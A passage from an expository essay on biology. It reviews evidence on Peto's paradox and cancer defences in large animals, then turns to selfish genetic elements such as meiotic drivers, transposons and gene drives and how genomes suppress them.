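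These predictions are crude because they assume that every cell has the same cancer risk, which Ducasse, Ujvari and colleagues (2015) question in *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis*. Nerve cells, for example, hardly ever divide, and counting stem cells would be better than counting all cells. Nobody knows exactly how much cancer an elephant should get, but the estimate would have to change by many orders of magnitude to close the gap between predicted and observed rates.

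### Counting cancers in zoo animals

Vets examine many zoo animals after death, and researchers have used their records to compare hundreds of species. In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2022) used data on 110,148 adult zoo mammals of 191 species. They measured deaths from cancer, counting a tumour only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death, and adjusted for age and shared ancestry.

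Vincze and colleagues found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of both body mass and life expectancy. The risk did vary with diet, and was highest in carnivores that eat other mammals. The heaviest species in the data weighed about 1.5 tonnes, much less than an elephant.

Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, counted tumours that pathologists found, whether or not the animal died of them. They collected 16,049 post-mortem records from 99 institutions, covering 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, with at least 20 animals of each species. On average, 9.8% of the mammals had a malignant tumour, compared with 4.3% of the birds and reptiles. Individual species differed much more. When benign tumours are included, 63% of ferrets had a tumour, but fewer than 1.3% of common porpoises did.

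With each tenfold increase in body mass, the share of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points. The share with a malignant tumour rose by 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Species with longer pregnancies had fewer tumours, and large animals tend to have long pregnancies, so the two effects partly cancelled out. When Compton and colleagues compared species with similar gestation times, the share with a malignant tumour did rise with mass, by 0.68 points for each tenfold increase. The final version of the study, published in 2025, also found the increase in malignant tumours only after allowing for gestation.

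Compton and colleagues suggest that species with long pregnancies may devote more resources to controlling cell division. Slower early development might also prevent mutations in the embryo, which are especially dangerous because an embryonic cell passes its mutations on to a large part of the body.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, matched the tumour records from that study with body sizes for 263 species and found that larger species had more malignant tumours, both in birds and mammals and in amphibians and reptiles. For birds and mammals, the number of malignant tumours grew with body mass to the power of 0.126. A species ten times heavier would therefore have about a third more of them, and a species 1,000 times heavier would have 2.4 times as many. Given the uncertainty in the exponent, the 2.4 could be as low as 1.2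 or as high as 4.6.

### Why the same records gave different results

Compton and colleagues calculated the percentage of animals with tumours in each species and fitted a straight line, giving more weight to species with more records. In this model, every tenfold increase in mass adds the same number of percentage points. Butler and colleagues modelled the number of tumours in each species, with the number of animals examined as one of the predictors. In their model, every tenfold increase in mass multiplies the expected number of tumours by the same factor.

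Lynch points out that tumour percentages cannot fall below zero and are at or near zero in many species, which breaks an assumption of the method that Compton and colleagues adapted. Butler and colleagues add that a percentage doesn't evolve the way a body does, since it also depends on how many animals a vet examined. But their own model leaves out 11 species that fitted badly, including the ferret and the budgerigar, which have some of the highest tumour rates. They report similar results with these species included.

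The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Butler and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had linked malignancy to body size across species. Carlo Maley, who worked on the earlier analysis, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases of cancer* that this was wrong because his group had found such a link, especially after controlling for gestation time.

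The more novel claim in the 2025 paper is that birds and mammals whose size changed more rapidly as they evolved had fewer malignant tumours than other species of the same size. Butler and colleagues estimated how much each species' size had changed over its whole evolutionary history, compared with what would be expected in the time available. Accounting for this history lowers the Asian elephant's predicted rate of malignancy by 56%, to about the rate expected of a tiger, which has a tenth of the elephant's mass. The reduction was only 12% for a fruit bat 30,000 times smaller than the elephant. Butler and colleagues take this as a sign that lineages evolved better control of cell growth as they became large. They found no such pattern in amphibians and reptiles.

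### Is a small rise still a paradox?

Simons replied that Butler and colleagues had tested the wrong prediction. Peto's puzzle is that risk should rise enormously with body size and does not, rather than that it doesn't rise at all. Simons reads their results as an increase in malignancy from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If the risk per cell stayed the same, that increase in mass would raise a 2.5% risk to practically 100%.

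Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*, and noted that Butler and colleagues themselves say that species grew larger without the cancer burden expected for their size. They also questioned the measure of evolutionary change, which treats shrinking and growing alike. A lineage that shrank quickly may have kept the strong defences of its larger ancestors, while one that grew quickly may not yet have evolved strong enough defences. Lynch suggests that both sides can be right, because the paradox is false if it means that size makes no difference, but true if it means that large animals get less cancer than their size predicts.

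In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed seven sets of zoo data with a third method, which records whether or not each animal had a tumour. Among mammals, larger species had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, so the disagreement with Vincze and colleagues may come partly from what each study counted. Large animals may get slightly more cancers and be better at surviving them, but Dujon and colleagues caution that both estimates are very uncertain.

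Butler's group published a second analysis in November 2025, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*. Benign and malignant tumours were both more common in larger birds and mammals, but only malignant tumours were less common in lineages whose size had changed quickly. This would make sense if the defences had evolved against cancer in particular, because benign tumours do much less harm. Tumours were also more common in groups of birds that had split into new species faster.

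In February 2026, Compton, Boddy and colleagues called the statistical model behind both papers "deeply flawed" in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*. They argued that it adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers for a species of a given size, however many animals the vets examined. That description seems inconsistent with the model, since count models of this type normally multiply the expected number of cancers and so take the number of animals into account. But they also reanalysed the data with the percentage method and found that neither the speed of size change nor the rate of forming new species had a significant link to tumours in birds or mammals.

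Butler's group does not seem to have published a reply to this letter. The claim that fast-growing lineages have better defences therefore depends on the choice of method, and researchers who know the data well still disagree about it.

### The limits of zoo records

Many species in these studies have only a few dozen records. If 5% of a species develop cancer, a sample of 20 animals will contain no cancer about 36% of the time. If 10% develop it, the chance is still 12%. Dujon and colleagues found that this uncertainty is large in more than half of the measurements.

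Zoo animals also eat different food from wild animals, receive veterinary care and are protected from predators. Living longer than they would in the wild could inflate their cancer rates, although Compton and colleagues found that most animals with tumours died before reaching their species' average lifespan. Butler and colleagues found no effect of age at death on tumours in birds and mammals, but they had ages for only 61 of those species.

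Zoo species are also an unrepresentative sample of the animal kingdom. Lynch estimates that researchers have cancer data for about 1.3% of vertebrate species. The heaviest mammal in Compton and colleagues' records weighed about three tonnes, so the records include no great whales, for which the paradox should be most extreme.

Better data may change the estimated slope or show that it differs between groups, but they are very unlikely to show that a mammal with 1,000 times as many cells has close to 1,000 times the cancer risk. Large and long-lived species must therefore have a much lower risk per cell, and biologists have studied elephants and whales to find out how.

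### Elephants destroy damaged cells

Humans have two copies of one p53 gene, *TP53*. Elephants have about 20 such genes, or 40 copies, according to *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk*. Damaged elephant cells destroy themselves more readily than human cells do. Elephants also have a duplicate of another gene, *LIF*, which p53 switches on after DNA damage and which helps kill the cell.

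The extra copies may also make p53 harder to disable. In a human cell, one faulty copy of TP53 can leave only one in 16 of the groups of four p53 proteins fully normal. If all 40 of an elephant's copies were equally active, one faulty copy would leave (39/40)⁴, or about 90%, of the groups normal. The copies are probably not equally active, so the real protection is likely to be smaller.

It is less clear how much this protects living elephants. *Paradoxical indeed* cites two studies in which about 41% of Asian elephants had a tumour, but the share with a malignant tumour was 0.4% in one and 14.6% in the other. African elephants, which are larger, seem to get fewer tumours than Asian ones. Butler and colleagues found less malignancy in Asian elephants than their model predicted, but not by an exceptional margin.

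A stronger response to DNA damage doesn't explain low cancer rates in general either. Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 mammals, including the Asian elephant, to radiation and to a cancer drug that damages DNA. Species whose cells responded more strongly tended to have fewer tumours, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

### Bowhead whales repair their DNA

The bowhead whale can live for more than 200 years and weigh more than 80 tonnes, so one might expect its cells to need more mutations than human cells before they turn cancerous. Earlier experiments on fibroblasts had found such a difference between mice and people. Researchers had to alter two pathways to make a mouse cell cancerous and five for a human cell.

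Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues repeated this test with bowhead whale fibroblasts in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (2025) and got the opposite result. They gave human and whale cells a permanently active *Ras* gene, and telomerase so that the cells could keep dividing. The whale cells formed tumours in mice once the researchers also disabled p53 and RB, another tumour suppressor. Human cells needed one more change, to an enzyme called PP2A. Whale cells also had less p53 activity than human cells and were no more likely to self-destruct after DNA damage.

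The whale cells were better at preventing mutations. They repaired breaks through both DNA strands more often and more accurately than mouse, cow or human cells did. When the researchers cut the same gene in cells from all four species, the whale cells had the largest share of error-free copies afterwards. Tumours grown from whale cells also had fewer new mutations than those from human or mouse cells.

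Part of the explanation seems to be a protein called CIRBP, which is abundant in bowhead cells but almost undetectable in most other mammals tested. Adding the whale's version to human cells improved both main ways that cells repair double-strand DNA breaks. Fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and survived radiation better.

Firsanov and colleagues argue that repairing damaged cells may suit a very long-lived animal better than killing them, because repair preserves the cells. This would fit the finding that mice with overactive p53 resisted cancer but aged early. But the paper's experiments used fibroblasts, while most human cancers start in epithelial cells, which line organs and cover the body. The experiments also don't show how often whales get cancer, or how much of their resistance comes from CIRBP.

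### How defences scale with size

If a single malignant cell can kill an animal, each cell in a species with 1,000 times as many cells must be about 1,000 times less likely to become malignant for the risk to stay the same. Honeybee colonies face less of this problem because one egg-laying worker does little harm, unless she is a parasitic Cape honeybee. Workers in a colony of 40,000 therefore don't need to be more reliable than workers in a colony of 4,000.

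If a cell needs six changes to become cancerous, making each change only about 3.2 times rarer cuts the risk per cell about a thousandfold, because 3.2⁶ is about 1,000. The same arithmetic explains why whale cells can be safe despite needing fewer changes, since better repair lowers the chance of every change they do need.

Slower mutation seems to explain much of the lifespan half of the paradox. Alex Cagan and colleagues sequenced 208 gut crypts from 56 animals of 16 mammal species. *From mice to humans* reports that long-lived species gained fewer mutations per year, and that animals of different species ended their lives with similar totals. If people gain mutations 30 times more slowly than mice, their longer life adds nothing to the predicted risk, and the factor of 700 million disappears. The totals still varied about threefold between species, according to *A Test of the Adaptive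 Lag Hypothesis*, compared with a 40,000-fold range in body mass. In a six-step model, a threefold difference would change the risk about 700-fold.

Some of this protection may not have evolved as a defence. Larger animals use less energy per gram of tissue, so their cells may produce fewer of the reactive chemicals that damage DNA. Energy use rises with about the 3/4 power of body mass, so a gram of tissue in an animal 1,000 times heavier uses about 5.6 times less energy. If mutations fell in proportion, that would offset the added risk from living 5.6 times as long, but not the risk from having more cells. Lower risk that arose only this way would not count as enforcement.

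Species also differ in which defences they strengthened, and Dujon and colleagues list several examples. Rodents heavier than about 10 kilograms switch off telomerase in most of their cells. Naked mole rats are small but live unusually long, and their cells stop dividing when only lightly crowded. Bats seem to rely on strong immune systems. In large cats, genes for DNA repair show signs of recent selection, according to *Genomic Insights Into the Body Size Evolution in Felidae*.

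Researchers chose many of these animals because they were large or long-lived, which makes it easy to credit any unusual gene they have with preventing cancer. It is well established that cancer risk per cell falls steeply as species get larger, but how much each defence contributes is mostly unknown.

Better defences also take time to evolve, which may be why size raises cancer risk much more clearly within a species than between species. A tall person has more cells than a short one but inherits much the same defences. Dog breeders probably produced giant breeds too quickly for stronger defences to evolve. The increase in cancer deaths with size among dogs is consistent with a multistage model in which a cell needs four mutations to become cancerous.

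## Genes that cheat at inheritance and the genes that suppress them

Like almost every gene, a tumour suppressor such as *TP53* reaches the next generation only if the body it is in has offspring. But a gene can cheat by getting into more than its share of the body's eggs or sperm, and it can spread this way even if the body then has fewer offspring in total. Kinship doesn't prevent this, but the process that makes eggs and sperm usually does. When that process fails to stop a cheater, other genes in the same genome can suppress it.

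### Inheritance as a fair lottery

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one to each offspring. Meiosis determines which copy an egg or sperm receives. In meiosis, a cell duplicates its chromosomes and then divides twice, producing four cells with one set each. Each gene copy normally has a 1/2 chance of being passed on to a given offspring.

Suppose a mouse has ten offspring. If meiosis is fair, each of its two copies of a gene goes to about five of them, whatever the gene does. Leaving aside help to relatives, a mutation in that gene can become more common only if it raises the total above ten. The same is true of genes on every other chromosome, so selection across the whole genome favours whatever makes the mouse reproduce more. Okasha (2012) says in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance* that fair meiosis is arguably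 a prerequisite for cohesive organisms like ourselves.

Some genes do affect the lottery, and more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit them. Biologists call this drive.

### How much harm a driver can do and still spread

Suppose an ordinary animal in a stable population leaves two offspring, and a carrier of a new driver leaves 2*w*, where *w* is the carrier's fitness compared with everyone else's. Suppose also that a fraction *k* of the carrier's offspring inherit the driver. While the driver is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy and mate with animals that have none. Each carrier therefore leaves an average of 2*kw* carriers, and the driver spreads if

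2*kw* > 1.

With fair meiosis, *k* is 1/2 and the condition becomes *w* > 1, so a gene spreads only if it helps its carrier. If 95% of offspring inherit the driver, *w* only has to exceed 0.526, so the driver spreads even if it nearly halves its carrier's fitness.

| Share of offspring that inherit the gene | Loss of fitness below which it spreads |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
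| 83% | 40% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

Many drivers work in only one sex. The same condition applies to them if the loss of fitness is also limited to that sex. The condition holds only while a driver is rare. Once a driver is common, many animals inherit two copies, and what happens to those animals determines how much further it spreads.

### Cheating in mice, flies and yeast

The *t* haplotype is a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that males with one copy pass it to 90–100% of their offspring. Early in sperm development, genes on the block make products that probably reach all the sperm and disturb SMOK, a protein that controls how their tails beat. Sperm that carry *t* also make a modified SMOK protein that stays inside them and partly restores normal swimming. The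 other sperm swim badly and seldom fertilise an egg.

Mice with two copies of *t* die before birth or are sterile, depending on the variant. If they all died and *t* did no other harm, the share of adults carrying it would settle at

1 − √((1 − *k*)/*k*),

which is 77% when *k* is 0.95. In wild populations, the share ranges from none to about 30%. Something else must be holding *t* down, such as harm to mice with one copy or chance losses in small populations.

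The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a driver called *Segregation Distorter*, or *SD*. Part of it is a shortened extra copy of a gene for a protein that helps move material in and out of the cell nucleus. *SD* targets a stretch of repeated DNA called *Responder* on the same pair of chromosomes. Sperm whose chromosome has more than about 100 of these repeats are vulnerable, but *SD* chromosomes have few repeats, so sperm carrying them survive. A male can pass a strong version of *SD* to all his offspring, yet fewer than 10% of these chromosomes carry *SD* in each wild population.

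Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested two explanations for why *Segregation Distorter* (*SD*) is rare, using 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina. Wild flies might have lost the repeats that *SD* targets, or genes elsewhere in the genome might protect the sperm. Only two strains had lost the repeats. When the researchers crossed the other 88 with flies carrying a strong *SD* chromosome, 74 strains (84%) reduced its share of the offspring to below 90%. The abstract gives a lower count of 52 suppressing strains out of 90, which is still more than half.

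A gene on another chromosome gains nothing from *SD*, because it ends up in half of the surviving sperm whichever chromosome 2 they carry, but it loses when its carrier becomes less fertile. In the same study, *SD* males with one strong suppressor on the X chromosome had 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 without it. The suppressor therefore benefits directly from rescuing the sperm that *SD* would otherwise destroy.

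Some of these suppressors may not have evolved to stop *SD*. They are common in a Texas population that has no *SD* chromosomes, though not in a Japanese one. Changes to many genes can weaken *SD*, and some of these changes may have spread for other reasons. Those changes would not count as enforcement, although they would still protect the flies that carry them.

Fission yeast has drivers that kill spores, the cells that meiosis produces in fungi. Each driver, one of a family of genes called *wtf*, codes for both a poison and an antidote. The poison reaches all four spores, while the antidote protects only those that inherit the gene. About half the spores from a mixed mating die, so *k* is close to 1, *w* is close to 1/2, and 2*kw* is close to 1. A rare spore killer therefore barely spreads at first. If a fraction *p* of the population carries it and cells mate at random, the share in the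 next generation is about

*p*/(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)).

In one generation, a driver at 1% frequency rises only to 1.01%, because few rivals are exposed to its poison, while a driver at 50% rises to 67%. In laboratory populations, the driver *wtf4* spread faster where cells mated at random than where they often mated with their own kind, according to *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*. The early generations matched the model closely, but the later ones did not, possibly because the populations had shrunk.

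A killer gene stops doing harm once every cell has it, because every spore then has the antidote. But when strains with different killers mate, each killer destroys the spores that lack its antidote, and few or none may survive. *Cheaters divide and conquer* (Bomblies, 2014) describes three killer genes that help keep one species of fission yeast from interbreeding with a close relative.

### How meiosis hinders cheating

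Most drivers that kill sperm need at least two parts, a killer and a version of the target that resists it. The driver spreads only if both are inherited together. But matching chromosomes exchange segments during meiosis (crossing over, or recombination), which can separate the two parts. A chromosome that ends up with the killer and the vulnerable target, called a suicide combination, destroys the sperm that carry it.

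Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, argued that recombination evolved partly because it breaks up drive systems. They showed that selection favours genes that increase crossing over, because this reduces the loss of fitness that drive causes. Haig (2010), in *Games in Tetrads*, specifies that this holds for genes unlinked to the driver, which suffer that loss without getting into more eggs or sperm.

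Haig and Grafen also suggested that dividing twice makes meiosis harder to exploit. Each of the four resulting cells has one sister, from which it separated at the second division, and two cousins, from which it separated at the first. If the parent cell's two copies of a gene differ, exactly one of these three relatives has the same version as the cell itself. If no crossover happens between the gene and the centromere, where the dividing cell attaches to the chromosome, that relative is always the sister, so a driver could safely harm the cousins. If exactly one crossover happens there, the sister never has the same version, and each cousin has it half the time. If the number of crossovers varies suitably from one meiosis to another, the chance is 1/3 for all three, and a driver that chooses its target by position does no better than one that chooses at random.

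The defence is far from complete. Inversions, segments of chromosome that have flipped end to end, prevent crossing over with the normal version and so keep a driver's parts together. The *t* haplotype has five of them, and *SD* chromosomes often have some too. Haig describes a race between unlinked genes that increase crossing over and inversions that stop it. The X and Y chromosomes barely recombine, so a killer on the X can attack any target found only on the Y. Researchers have identified more than 20 independent drivers on fruit-fly sex chromosomes and one on the other chromosomes. Part of the difference arises because drivers on the sex chromosomes are easier to notice, since they change the ratio of sons to daughters.

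Unlinked genes do not always benefit from making drive harder. In some of Haig's models, two interacting driving spores harm each other more than a driving spore harms a normal one. Selection on unlinked genes then favours patterns of crossing over that pair each driving spore with a normal one, and the driver becomes more common.

In egg production, only one of the four cells becomes an egg, so a chromosome that reliably gets into that cell drives without killing anything. In maize, a variant called *Ab10* has long arrays of repeated DNA that motor proteins pull towards the ends of the dividing cell. Carriers pass it to 70% to 83% of the offspring from their eggs. Discarding three cells may have begun as cheating. If all four cells could have survived, discarding three benefits the parent only if the survivor's fitness more than quadruples, but it benefits a gene in the survivor if that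 fitness more than doubles, because only two of the four cells would have carried the gene.

### The veil of ignorance

Fair meiosis resembles a thought experiment from political philosophy. John Rawls and John Harsanyi each imagined someone choosing how to organise society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they would become. Rawls thought a rational person would choose the society whose worst-off member did best. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of becoming anyone and concluded that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

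Okasha compares the genes in an organism to Harsanyi's chooser. Suppose an animal has two versions of a gene. With fair meiosis it has ten offspring, and each version goes to five. With drive it has six offspring, and one version goes to all of them while the other goes to none. A gene with an equal chance of being either version can expect five copies under fair meiosis and three under drive. Its expected number of copies is always half the number of offspring, so the arrangement that gives it the most copies on average also gives the animal the most offspring.

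The economist Amartya Sen and others objected that Harsanyi's utilities only represent each person's preferences and so don't establish a utilitarian conclusion. Okasha argues that the biological version escapes this objection. That seems right, because offspring, unlike preferences, can be counted and compared.

But genes don't choose anything, and Okasha presents the comparison partly as a test of how far biologists can usefully treat genes as rational agents. A single choice settles the rules behind Harsanyi's veil, whereas in meiosis selection has to keep acting against each new driver that arises. The comparison also applies only to genes that take part in the lottery. Genes in mitochondria, the energy-producing structures that have their own DNA, are an exception because they usually come from the mother alone.

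### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the genome acts as a "parliament of genes" that suppresses selfish genes. A selfish gene reduces the success of nearly all the other genes in the organism, so selection on those genes favours suppressing it. Because there are so many of them, at least one is likely to mutate in a way that suppresses the selfish gene.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) turns this argument into a mathematical model. It considers trait distorters, which are selfish genes that get passed on more often by changing some trait of the organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. In the basic model, a distorter reduces the organism's number of offspring, and stronger distortion increases both this loss and the gene's transmission advantage. A suppressor on another chromosome can switch the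 distorter off completely, but it reduces the organism's fitness by an amount that doesn't depend on the distorter's strength. The model assumes a large population that mates at random.

Their first result is that a suppressor spreads if suppressing the distorter reduces the organism's number of offspring less than the distorter does. Suppose switching off a distorter reduces an animal's offspring by 10%. A weak distorter that gets into 55% of offspring and reduces their number by 5% escapes suppression. One that gets into 70% of offspring and reduces their number by 20% is suppressed and then disappears from the population. In general, stronger distorters disappear faster.

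The second result is that weak distorters tend not to stay weak. In the example, a mutant distorter that gets into 70% of offspring replaces the one that gets into 55%, because its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm it does to its carriers. The new distorter is strong enough for a suppressor to spread. Selection on distorters therefore strengthens them until selection on the rest of the genome eliminates them.

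For the third result, Scott and West dropped the assumption that a suppressor always turns up quickly. They used Leigh's term "cabal" for all the genes that would benefit from the same distortion, and "commonwealth" for the rest. Suppose a genome has 10,000 genes, 400 of them in the cabal, and each gene has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of producing a new distorter or suppressor. The cabal produces a distorter about every 2,500 generations. The 9,600 other genes take about 104 generations to produce a suppressor. The trait is therefore distorted for about 104 of every 2,500 generations, or 4% of the time. If *θ* is the cabal's share of the genome and distorters and suppressors arise equally easily, the fraction is

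*θ*/(1 − *θ*).

Doubling the genome's size or the mutation rate halves both waiting times, so the fraction stays the same. Cabals in nature also seem to be small. The genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would benefit from more sons, make up about 0.1% of its genome. In women, the X chromosomes and mitochondrial genes, which would benefit from more daughters, make up about 4% of the genome.

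Small cabals lose because they produce fewer distorters and face more possible suppressors. This depends on suppressors evolving fairly easily. If they arose a tenth as often as distorters, a cabal with 4% of the genes would distort the trait about 42% of the time. Suppression must also do little harm to the organism. If it reduced an organism's offspring by 30%, distorters could reduce them by nearly 30% without being suppressed. Scott and West argue that suppression usually does little harm, since many suppressors work by destroying the distorter's messages before the cell makes any protein from them.

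*Dox*, a gene on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, damages sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Its suppressor, *Nmy*, evolved from a copy of *Dox*. RNA made from *Nmy* folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into short pieces that match *Dox*'s messenger RNA and cause the cell to destroy it.

Other evidence from fruit flies agrees with the model. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger drivers tend to have stronger suppression. In experiments on two species, suppression evolved after researchers introduced an X-linked driver. Crosses between species sometimes produce very uneven sex ratios, because the hybrids inherit a driver without the suppressor that had been hiding its effect.

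The model leaves out transposons, genes that spread by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and drivers such as *SD*. Neither needs to change a trait of the organism to spread. They are still a test of Leigh's broader idea that the rest of the genome will suppress a harmful gene, but not of Scott and West's equations.

### How well suppression works

The *P* element is a transposon that biologists first detected in *D. melanogaster* in the 1970s. When males that carry it mate with females that lack it, the offspring often have damaged chromosomes and are infertile. Ågren and colleagues report that American populations took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it. The flies silence it with small RNAs that match its sequence. The element has since entered *D. simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, and several strains of that species already seem able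 to silence it.

Suppression evolved even faster against *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring through the egg. Sons don't transmit it, and some strains kill male eggs, which can leave more food for their infected sisters. In the Great Eggfly butterfly, this can reduce males to a few per cent of a population. Every butterfly has one father and one mother, so if males are 2% of the adults, the average male has 49 times as many offspring as the average female. A butterfly gene that keeps male eggs alive therefore has a large advantage, and one did spread within a few generations. Scott and West cite a case in which a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter reached nearly every member of a population in about five generations.

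Mitochondria, which descend from bacteria, could cheat too. If offspring inherited them from both parents, a mitochondrion that multiplied faster could take over any mixed cell, even if it harmed the cell. Nearly all of a carrier's offspring would receive it, as with a driver whose *k* is close to 1. When only the mother passes on mitochondria, all her offspring get hers, selfish or not. A harmful mitochondrion then has no transmission advantage and spreads only if mothers that carry it leave more daughters.

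Ågren and colleagues argue that one-parent inheritance evolved at least partly for this reason, and their model supports the idea. The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* provides some further evidence. Its offspring get their mitochondria from one of its two mating types and their chloroplasts from the other. The alga removes the unwanted mitochondria and chloroplasts at different times and by different mechanisms, which may mean that it evolved a separate defence against each. But other advantages may also have favoured one-parent inheritance.

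One-parent inheritance also creates a new conflict, because males don't pass on their mitochondria. Several mitochondrial genes in plants stop their carriers from producing pollen, and genes in the nucleus restore fertility. In the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, this male sterility is rare in the wild but appears when researchers cross the plant with a related species. Animal mitochondria seem to cause less conflict, possibly because most have kept only a dozen or so genes.

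### Resistance to engineered drivers

Geneticists are trying to build their own drivers, called gene drives, to spread useful traits through wild populations. For example, a gene drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. The most common design cuts the matching chromosome at the place where the drive would sit, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. If this works in 90% of the cells that make eggs or sperm, 95% of the offspring inherit the drive. By the condition above, the drive can then spread even if it lowers the mosquito's fitness by up to 47%.

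Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends without copying the drive, which can leave a changed sequence that the drive no longer recognises. Natural variants may also resist it. Resistance spreads faster the more the drive harms its carriers, so it is a particular problem for drives designed to shrink a population. Ågren and colleagues conclude that the most promising drives do little harm to their carriers or target a place where resistance mutations are unlikely to work.

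However, resistance may arrive too late to keep a drive from spreading widely. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018) reports simulations in which drives often reached more than 30% of a population across a wide range of fitness costs. Presgraves and colleagues expect that suppressors would also eventually evolve elsewhere in the genome. These could silence either the drive or the useful gene it carries. If they silenced only the useful gene, the drive could keep spreading without doing what it was designed to do.

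### Where suppression fails

Transposons make up about half of the human genome. Sexual reproduction helps explain how a harmful one can spread. Suppose an animal inherits one copy, which inserts a second copy into an unrelated chromosome before the animal produces eggs or sperm. Three-quarters of the offspring then inherit at least one copy (*k* = 0.75), so the transposon spreads if it reduces the animal's fitness by less than a third. Most insertions probably reduce it by far less.

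Many of the transposon copies that make up half the genome have decayed until they can no longer move, and others have taken on useful functions, so not all of them are still cheating. But suppression evidently did not stop them from accumulating, and a species can lose control of them. In the alpine plant *Arabis alpina*, transposon sequences now take up more DNA than the whole genome of some related species.

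Presgraves and colleagues suggest that silencing drivers could leave a cell with fewer proteins to silence transposons, if the proteins that work with small RNAs are in limited supply. In *D. melanogaster*, most of the RNAs in one small-RNA pathway match *Stellate*, a gene on the X chromosome that can drive. The species has evolved a new way to regulate two of the pathway's proteins, possibly in response. This evidence is indirect, and nobody seems to have shown that suppressing a driver makes transposons more active.

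Biologists long regarded *Stellate* as a relic that the fly had already suppressed. According to *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, a 2026 overview, new genetic work by McCormick and Clark suggests that it probably still drives in wild flies, which would mean that suppression can look more complete than it is.

Other drivers persist even though their activity is undisputed. Researchers have searched extensively for suppressors of the *t* haplotype and of a driver on the X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, but have found no clear ones, even though both drivers are very old. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers prompt suppressors and others don't. Drivers can persist without taking over partly because much of the harm appears only in organisms with two copies. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* examined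 a version of *Ab10* that harms only plants with two copies. This version could always invade, but it replaced the normal chromosome for only about 1.5% of the parameter values tested, and both persisted for the rest.

Some drivers also avoid suppression or decay by moving. Spore killers of the *wtf* family have persisted in fission yeasts for more than 100 million years, partly because copies have reached new places in the genome where they can drive again. In the fungus *Podospora anserina*, two spore killers sit inside a giant transposon, which can carry them elsewhere in the genome.

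Nobody knows how common drive is. Presgraves and colleagues argue that it is more widespread than biologists have assumed, because strong drivers often end up suppressed or present in every member of a species, and then no longer have a visible effect. Weak drivers are hard to detect. A researcher would have to count about 10,000 offspring to tell a driver that gets into 51% of them from a gene that gets into 50%.

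## What the biological cases share and where they differ

Honeybee colonies, microbial fruiting bodies, animal bodies and genomes differ in what polices cheaters, which signs reveal a cheater and how much harm a mistake does.

| | Honeybee colonies | Social amoebae and myxobacteria | Animal bodies | Genomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who cheats | Workers that lay eggs | Strains or mutants that avoid dying for the group | Mutant cells | Drivers and transposons |
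| What the cheater gains | Sons of her own | More than its share of the spores | More descendants, usually only until the body dies | A place in more than half of the offspring |
| Who enforces | Other workers | Cells of other strains, though high relatedness does most of the work | The damaged cell, its neighbours and the immune system | Genes elsewhere in the genome |
| Why enforcing pays | Workers raise closer relatives and may save the colony food | The enforcing strain makes more spores itself | The body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes | Other genes lose when their carrier has fewer offspring |
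| What the enforcers respond to | Probably a chemical mark on eggs | Surface proteins that differ between strains | DNA damage, growth signals, unfamiliar protein fragments | Often the cheater's own genetic sequence |
| Sanction | Eating the egg, sometimes attacking the layer | Separation or, in *Myxococcus*, killing | Arrest, death or expulsion of the cell | Silencing the gene or protecting its targets |
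| Cost of a mistake | An egg that the queen soon replaces | Partners that could have helped to build a fruiting body | Healthy cells, some of them irreplaceable | Mostly unmeasured |
| How it fails | Eggs that resemble the queen's | Thorough mixing of strains | Mutations that disable p53 or hide the cell | Linked genes that shield the driver, or no suppressor arises |

The microbial column is the least certain, because killing and separation between strains may have evolved for reasons other than cheating.

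Most enforcers respond to a sign that accompanies cheating, so a cheater can escape by changing that sign, as anarchic bees do, or by breaking whatever detects it, as a cell does when it loses p53. Transposons have more trouble escaping the small RNAs that silence them, because those RNAs match the transposons' own sequences.

Enforcers probably act less readily when their mistakes do more harm, which may be why the body restrains its T cells more than a honeybee colony restrains the workers that eat other workers' eggs.

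### When policing pays

An animal that polices its group bears a cost, while the benefit goes to everyone, including members that police nobody. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, modelled how policing could spread anyway. Imagine animals that share a pasture. Each can compete for a larger share, but the competition damages the pasture and leaves less for all. An animal's fitness is

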